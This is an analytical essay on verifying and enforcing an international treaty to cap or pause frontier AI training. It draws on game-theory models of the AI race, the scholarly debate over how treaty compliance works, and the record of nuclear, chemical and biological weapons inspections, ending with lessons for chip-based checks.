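Inspectors are less likely to catch a secret project if its breakout time is shorter. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding such a project each month. A six-month project then has a 26% chance (0.8^6) of escaping detection, while a two-month project has a 64% chance (0.8^2). To catch 95% of six-month projects, inspectors would need a monthly detection rate of 39%. For two-month projects, they would need 78%.

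These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, the other side needs time to respond. If that takes two months, inspectors must find a six-month project within four months, and the chance of missing it rises to 41%. Second, the calculation treats each month's chance of detection as independent, whereas a well-hidden project may stay hidden for the same reason every month. Suppose inspectors can't find half of all projects, and have a 40% monthly chance of finding each of the others. They still have a 20% chance of finding a random project in the first month, but a six-month project now escapes detection 52% of the time.

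Gan's model includes both a one-time breakout and the cost of monitoring. In the paper's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. A cheater is caught in time with probability q and then gets only 1, so cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That is no better than restraint once q reaches 32%. This threshold is surprisingly low, but at that detection rate an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Such a treaty works only if neither government is more reckless, or more tempted to cheat, than the model assumes. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and has no evidence for their size.

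The model's more robust result is that cheating becomes harder to deter as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The time the lagging country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and the required intensity of monitoring roughly doubles. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the beginning. If the lagging country had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day.

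### Can rivals know too much about each other?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a case in which rivals should not learn as much as possible about each other's AI, even if secrecy makes cheating easier. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

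A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster if e = 1 and a 40% risk if e = 0.5.

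When teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, this pressure is weaker. Cutting safety then improves a team's odds only slightly, and it makes the AI more dangerous in every case where the team would have won anyway. For μ = 2, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
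| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This model shows that knowing a close rival's strength can be harmful when nothing limits the race. Its teams can't make an agreement, so it doesn't show that inspections are harmful. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Inspectors have to report whether a training run stayed under the cap, but they don't have to report how good the resulting model is, so treaty designers should probably keep the two kinds of information separate. If the treaty collapsed, benchmark scores showing that the two sides were nearly level would encourage both to cut corners.

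### If nobody can win the race

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on what people expect the winner to get. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for disaster, so it could hardly lead to any other conclusion. The paper's argument therefore depends on its claim that governments see domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a distant one.

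The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise thinks that a treaty would be very unstable, because a state could break out of it too easily and would gain too much by doing so. Hunter Ash, another critic of AI treaties, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear AI most believe that building a superintelligence amounts to using it. A state that kept its word would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

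Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and their problem is trusting each other enough to achieve it.

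The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how large the danger has to be. Suppose that winning with a controllable AI is worth 10, losing to a rival's controllable AI is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −90 to everyone. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. A state's payoffs then depend on the probability that the winner loses control:

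| Outcome | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both build (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Its rival builds alone (S) | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt. If losing control is k times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from one to the other at a risk of 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, as in the table, that is 10%. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if losing control were just as bad as winning is good (k = 1).

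How bad it would be to lose to a rival affects how much trust the parties need, but not the switching point. At a 20% risk, a state with these payoffs should restrain itself if it is at least 44% confident in its rival. If losing were four times as bad, it would need to be at least 67% confident.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a pause delays superintelligence but doesn't rule it out, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the model produces a stag hunt when the harm from losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. Below that range both states race, and above it each would pause even if the other didn't. At the same 15% risk, the blog post's model puts the lower boundary at 5.7. The two models use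 different scales and different ideas of a pause, so neither number deserves much confidence. But both support the point that a fairly small risk can change states' incentives if the harm is large enough.

For that to happen, a government has to believe that losing control of an AI would ruin the country that built it, and that being careful wouldn't prevent this. The second belief is the weaker part of the argument. If everyone else has stopped, a cheater is under less pressure and can spend more time on safety. Gan's example allows for this by assuming a 20% risk of catastrophe when one country advances and 40% when both do. A government that thought it could reduce the risk to 5% by working slowly in secret would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

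Both governments also have to hold these beliefs, and each has to know that the other does. Suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B at 5%. B will then build whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will build too, because building gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. One optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. A gap in capability can also start a race. Roussel and colleagues find cases where the leading country is cautious and pauses, but the country behind it races because it has a small chance of overtaking.

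Some evidence suggests that the people involved take the danger seriously. According to the blog post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. But company heads don't decide whether states sign treaties, and a remark in a speech is weak evidence of how a government would weigh the risk against a military lead. Everyone is racing, but that doesn't show that they dismiss the danger, since players in a stag hunt also race when they distrust each other.

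In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) sensibly argues that the two countries have something to negotiate about because neither gains from losing control of AI. The agreement should still make cheating detectable and leave the cheater worse off. This design works in a stag hunt, where the checks reassure each country that the other is complying, and it might work in a prisoner's dilemma, where they deter cheating.

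A large shared danger can also weaken deterrence. If a mutual race is worse for each side than letting the other win, the game becomes what Jervis calls Chicken, and each side has a reason to cheat and dare the other to respond. Gan finds this problem in a version of the model where an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At the start of a pause, the leading country would rather do nothing than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the other side. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Until then, the parties would need a different penalty, one the injured side would be willing to impose.

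## Do states keep treaties because they are helped to or because they are made to?

Many scholars of international law think real governments rarely behave as they do in game theory, where they work out in every period whether they would gain by cheating. These scholars, whom their critics call the managerial school, hold that most states mean to keep their treaties and that those which fall short usually need help. The enforcement school replies that states comply easily with treaties that require little of them, and that a treaty requiring a real sacrifice needs a threat of punishment behind it. The managerial school would have the drafters of an AI agreement spend their effort on consultation and technical aid, and the enforcement school on penalties.

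### Why most breaches might be honest

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the managerial view. They adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they think nobody could measure whether states usually comply. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They give three reasons for the assumption. First, recalculating costs and benefits takes up officials' time, so a bureaucracy follows an established rule unless something important changes. Second, states choose which treaties to join, usually after long negotiations at home and abroad, so a treaty already reflects their interests to some extent. Third, governments feel bound by law and expect others to feel bound too. A new Soviet missile defence would have worried Washington in any case, but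 building one in breach of a treaty would have damaged the whole relationship.

They trace most breaches to three causes:

- Unclear texts. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese firms "volunteered" to limit their sales. Whether this broke the agreement was open to argument.
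- Weak capacity. Many treaties bind governments but aim to change what private firms do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.
- Changed conditions and slow change. Economies take years to adjust to a new rule, and circumstances shift in the meantime, so a state can look like a violator while it is moving in the right direction.

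Each cause of noncompliance suggests a remedy: procedures for settling disputes about the text, technical and financial aid, and transparency, which over time brings national policy closer to the agreed standard. In practice these remedies merge into what Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". The other parties ask a suspected violator to explain itself and answer its excuses one by one, until it has to either comply or openly defy the treaty. Chayes and Chayes cite a Soviet radar that Moscow agreed to dismantle after years of such argument. They would reserve sanctions for egregious cases, since sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

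They also don't think a treaty needs perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstates average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate it. A treaty can also start with weak obligations and tighten them. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals, and in 1990 to phase them out.

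### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what others conclude from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

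States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Comparing compliance rates therefore means little without some measure of how hard each treaty is to keep. Downs and colleagues propose the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its pollution by 25% anyway, a treaty that demands a 30% cut has a depth of only five percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so they suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of signing or from the previous trend.

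The level of compliance with an agreement does not always show its depth, or how much it requires behaviour to change. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that whaling quotas for a long time roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so actual compliance may have been lower. Los Angeles, by contrast, has never met the American limits on ozone pollution, but the number of days a year in breach fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999.

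### The tariff model

To show why deeper treaties need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and consider cutting them by the same amount. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if one cheats, both return to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods.

Let x be the size of the cut, and let d again be the weight of a payoff one period later. In the model's payoff formula, the immediate gain from cheating grows with x², so a cut twice as deep is four times as tempting to break. The benefit of the treaty grows roughly in proportion to x for small cuts. If the gain is Kx² and the benefit per period is Bx, where K and B are constants, then n periods of punishment deter cheating when

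Kx² ≤ Bx(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Dividing both sides by Kx gives the deepest cut that the punishment can sustain:

x ≤ (B/K)(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

With d = 0.95, the sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two, 7.6 for ten and 19 for a punishment that never ends. Longer punishments therefore support deeper cuts, but with diminishing returns. In the full model, where the benefit also grows more slowly as cuts deepen, a 5% cut needs two periods of punishment, and a 37.19% cut, the deepest that any punishment can sustain, needs punishment that never ends.

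The 37% figure depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI development a treaty could restrict. But there will be some ceiling whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Downs and colleagues also assume that each side notices every breach, and poor inspections would lower the ceiling. Punishments from outside the treaty, such as trade sanctions, would raise it.

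### Cases and replies

Trade policy offers some of the best evidence for the enforcement school. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members often broke the rules to please industries at home. When they agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Fishing agreements under eleven international commissions had weak enforcement and poor compliance. Rich states could have monitored their own fleets, but saw little point in restraining them while other countries' fleets ignored the rules.

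Downs and colleagues also reinterpret some of the managerial school's successes. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol took effect, which suggests that it required little that its members weren't already doing. Similarly, they point out that the second US-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Even some of Chayes and Chayes's examples involve threats. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 after the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and other countries had threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto.

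Managerial scholars reply that multilateral bodies rarely punish states for breaking treaties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, answers that punishment would also be rare if the threat of it were effective, because states wouldn't test it. He also doubts that violations blamed on unclear texts or weak capacity are unintentional. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they couldn't agree on it, and governments tend to find the money for inspectors when voters care. In such cases, aid can make compliance worse by rewarding states that fall short.

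A related school, which Downs calls transformationalist, argues that penalties scare states away and turn discussions into quarrels. Its supporters would bring nearly everyone into a soft agreement and let years of meetings change what governments want. Downs compared 14 such environmental agreements with seven that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. Almost a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing, while the strict ones grew on average to about four times their original membership. But seven agreements is a small sample, and the strict ones may have started with the keenest states.

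All 21 came from a set of 50 environmental agreements, most of which had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Across all 50, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between the strength of enforcement and the depth of cooperation, which he measured crudely by how much behaviour had changed since signing. Enforcement might have caused the change, or states that were serious about change might have been more willing to accept enforcement. Either way, governments that made demanding commitments evidently saw some point in penalties.

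### Do treaties constrain or only select?

The orchestra problem is a case of selection bias. If only states that already intend to comply sign a treaty, its members will behave better than non-members even if the treaty has no effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug.

The study examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement, in which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted these payments in 26% of cases and non-signatories in 76%. Beth Simmons had earlier adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

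Von Stein found that most of the improvement came before states signed. Over the roughly four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This fits the IMF's general advice to countries, which was to sign only after removing their restrictions. Von Stein then estimated the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, to account for factors that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In that model, signing had little effect of its own.

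Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection bias is a problem but reject von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them later, so evidence that willing states sign doesn't show that the treaty has no effect on them afterwards. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong statistical assumptions. States may also have lifted restrictions before signing because they expected the promise to bind them. Von Stein considers this unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing. The size of the treaty's effect remains uncertain, but both sides agree that a raw compliance rate cannot measure it.

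A broader review partly supports both schools. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Treaties that had an impact did so more through socialisation and norms than through long legal processes, much as the managerial school would expect. But enforcement was the only feature drafters could control that showed potential to improve other kinds of treaty, including security treaties.

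### How deep would limits on AI be?

An AI agreement could be shallow or deep, depending on what it limits and on where the parties set the threshold:

| Limit, from shallow to deep | What a state gives up | Likely cause of a breach | School that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | Some secrecy | Unclear terms, poor reporting by companies | Managerial |
| Licensing | The models its regulator rejects | Weak regulators, or lenient ones | Both |
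| A cap below the current frontier | Its largest training runs | Deliberate cheating | Enforcement |
| A pause | All frontier training | Deliberate cheating | Enforcement |

Downs himself mentions procedures for reporting nuclear accidents as agreements that need no enforcement, because no party gains by breaking them. Warnings about an escaped AI model would probably be similar, since the country that lost control would want help containing it. Advance notice of a training run is a slightly deeper commitment because a rival learns what is coming. Still, many missed notices would have innocent explanations. Two governments might disagree about whether further training of an old model counts as a new run, or a company might not have told its government.

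It is harder to say whether compliance with a licensing commitment depends on help or enforcement. A state that would regulate its developers anyway gives up very little by promising to do so, and if its regulator can't test a frontier model properly, foreign experts could help. But a government could also tell its regulator to approve whatever the leading national company wanted. Other states would struggle to tell this from incompetence, and technical aid wouldn't fix it.

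The depth of a cap depends on where it is set. If it were larger than any run that developers are planning, states would comply almost perfectly and nothing would change, as happened with the whaling quotas. The proposed limit of 10^24 operations, which ten thousand good chips would reach in about three days, is very deep by comparison.

Unlike the tariff treaty, a fixed limit on AI gets deeper with time. Suppose that without an agreement the largest training run would grow fourfold every year. A cap at today's size would then require runs to be 75% smaller than they would otherwise be after one year, and 94% smaller after two. A penalty that was sufficient when the parties signed could become too weak within a year or two. This is a problem for the managerial strategy of starting with easy obligations and adding enforcement later if necessary.

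Fear of AI could instead reduce the need for enforcement. If a government became convinced that the next training run might escape its control, it would want to stop training even if its rivals continued. A pause would then be shallow for that government, requiring little that it wouldn't do anyway. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A serious accident might therefore make a pause much easier to enforce, but treaty drafters can't plan on one.

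### Why both schools want transparency

The two schools agree that parties need to know what the others are doing. The managerial school holds that this information reassures states that comply, exposes those that don't to awkward questions, and can deter deliberate cheats. Downs and colleagues think it matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

Chayes and Chayes use oil pollution from tankers as an example, and so do Downs and colleagues. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily check, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. Owners disliked the cost, but compliance was close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks,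 while Downs and colleagues emphasise that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines.

The tank requirement probably worked because it was easy to check and expensive to break. An AI agreement could be made easier to check by requiring equipment that inspectors can examine, such as chips that record their own use, instead of relying only on promises about what companies will compute. Making violations expensive would be harder, because a port can hold a foreign ship, whereas a state's data centres stay on its own territory.

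## What did nuclear, chemical and biological treaties check, and what did they miss?

Weapons inspectors have long had the same handicap that AI inspectors would have, because missiles, reactors and laboratories also stay on their owner's territory. Their record is the best evidence on whether rivals can check each other. They have been good at checking what a state declared, but most of the serious cheating happened elsewhere, at sites or in activities that the treaty gave nobody a practical right to examine.

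No treaty tried to detect every violation. American officials aimed for "effective verification", which is essentially UNIDIR's test of whether a violation can be detected in time to act. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that the response also had to deny the violator any benefit. How strict verification must be depends on the treaty, because ten hidden warheads matter little between states with thousands each, but one bomb matters a great deal in a country that has promised to have none.

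### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each of these states declares where its nuclear material is and how much it has. Inspectors check these declarations by counting, weighing, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a storage area.

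The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives numbers for how much material matters and how fast inspectors must notice a loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

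The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a guideline that the time taken to detect missing nuclear material should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. Inspectors check the most dangerous material too rarely to meet this guideline. They visit about once a month, so a state that removed plutonium metal the day after a visit could in principle have the components ready almost three weeks before the next one. Critics also argue that a bomb needs only a half to an eighth of the IAEA's official quantities. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, which few states could do unnoticed.

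Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they combine rough checks on many with careful checks on a few. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state could steal 8 kg by emptying four cans or by taking 100 grams from each of 80. An empty can is easy to recognise, but inspectors would have to check about 440 cans for a 90% chance of finding one of the four. Detecting a missing 100 grams takes a sensitive instrument, but inspectors would only have to measure 28 randomly chosen cans for the same chance of finding one of the 80. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection.

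These methods seem to work. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected facility. Seven states still pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, and most of them bypassed the inspections.

Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb for about a decade, in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and came close to having one. Inspectors learned this only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them far wider powers. The standard inspection agreement, written in the early 1970s, concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Its negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plant. They also doubted that most states could produce bomb material on their own, and they thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked.

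Ordinary inspections in North Korea detected a false declaration about as well as anyone could have hoped, but they didn't prevent a bomb. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that there had been several campaigns, so the true amount had to be larger. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003, after a decade of diplomacy, and tested a bomb in 2006.

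After Iraq, the IAEA adopted a Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also report things like centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. Inspectors may visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for stray particles of uranium. But they still need to know where to look. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret facilities. In three, the main lead came from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after its military defeat.

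The protocol has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state thought to have pursued a weapon while applying it. Iran denies this, but samples from three undeclared sites there contained unexplained uranium. The IAEA can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol for undeclared material or activities.

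### Missiles and warheads

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 in total. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

Russia developed the 9M729, a missile banned under the INF Treaty. A statement by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation* (2018), describes how Russia disguised it. The treaty let a state test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500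 km from a mobile one, so each test looked legal on its own.

The United States first complained in 2013, about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Proving that both launchers had fired the same missile probably required intercepted test data. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that Washington could not make its case in public because it had to protect such sources. Russia denied the accusations, and a 2016 meeting of the treaty's disputes commission made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

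Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because five years after the first complaint Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet number before the treaty. That seems right about detection, but effective verification also includes denying the violator any benefit, and six years of complaints didn't get Russia to remove any of the missiles.

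New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*, 2026). The host would open the nose of a missile, with the warheads under a soft cover, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the former Pentagon official Austin Long says that these visits helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and helped the Russians understand America's.

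While inspections continued, the United States certified every year that Russia was complying. Both sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia openly suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. RFE/RL reports that Thomas Wright, a former Biden administration official, calls what remained a "zombie extension" because the limits survived without inspections.

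New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this promise woefully insufficient and points out that there are still no negotiations.

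### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches further into private industry than the missile treaties did. Members declare their weapons and weapons factories, as well as civilian plants that make certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit these sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, over 70,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

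Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships had carried away by the middle of 2014. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and six months later international investigators blamed the Syrian government. The full extent of the programme was still unclear when the government fell in December 2024, and the OPCW began planning visits to more than 100 suspected sites. Inspectors had removed a large arsenal and suspected within about a year that there was more, but they couldn't find the rest while the government was hiding it.

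Small amounts are even harder to detect, because accounting for stockpiles would not reveal a few grams. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention by using chemical weapons to assassinate individuals.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspectors and required no declarations of laboratories or stocks. A member could take a suspicion to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected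 to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Inspectors might not have stopped the programme, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. But they could have asked why a civilian institute needed chambers for testing aerosols. A programme of that size would have been much harder to run if its managers had expected inspections.

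### The nuclear model for AI

In a study written mainly under contract to OpenAI's policy team, Baker considers whether an AI treaty would be harder to verify than the treaties states have already managed to verify. The rules Baker imagines would cover training runs on thousands of specialised chips, with attestation or similar mechanisms built into the chips. Baker expects most resistance to come from worries about secrecy and cost and from a lack of legal precedent, and finds that nuclear inspectors overcame comparable problems.

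The superpowers gave each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases, which is a precedent for requiring states to disclose the locations of large data centres. Governments have also admitted inspectors to uranium plants with secret centrifuges, a precedent for inspections that companies would dislike because they bring inspectors close to valuable designs. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be similar to or lower than that of nuclear inspections (the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022). Baker's estimate predates most of the boom in data centres, so the cost might now be much higher.

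Precedents for nuclear verification took time to build. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and only later looked for secret ones. The superpowers first monitored each other by satellite, then inspected intermediate-range missiles and finally long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can quickly strengthen, and developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

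The argument depends mostly on the second recommendation. Baker acknowledges that nuclear inspections have no obvious equivalent for checking what software and chips have done, so the optimistic conclusion holds only if someone solves a problem that nuclear inspectors never faced. Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and other researchers still expected states to be able to circumvent chip-based checks until research had made substantial progress. The gradual approach has a weakness too. The Additional Protocol came only after a near-disaster in Iraq, and took another six years. If breakout takes months, an AI agreement may collapse after its first big failure, before its members can learn from it.

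### How similar are AI and weapons?

AI is like nuclear weapons in some respects and like biological weapons in others:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Few, since microbes multiply | Advanced chips from very few makers |
| Visible plants | Often, though some states have hidden centrifuges | Rarely | Large data centres, but not small ones |
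| Dual use | Reactors produce power and plutonium | Medicine uses the same equipment | The same chips serve customers and train models |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | A sample can grow into a stockpile | A finished model is a file |
| Developers | Governments, with private power companies | Governments, with private laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Months |
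| Equal limits | Superpowers accepted them | Total ban | Untested |

The strongest similarity between nuclear weapons and AI is that both depend on scarce inputs. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which should make chips easier to track from the factory. The IAEA's sampling methods would also work for chips. If a site had replaced 400 of its 10,000 declared chips with dummies, inspectors who tested 57 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. But chips, unlike uranium, leave no telltale particles behind, so inspectors couldn't swab the walls of an emptied building to find out what had been there.

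Dual use is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor operator who wants a bomb has to remove the plutonium and process it, and inspectors can notice that material is missing, whereas a company can break a training cap without moving anything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. The lack of such a method matters little for a cap, since operations can be counted, but it matters a lot for a licence that depends on whether a model is dangerous.

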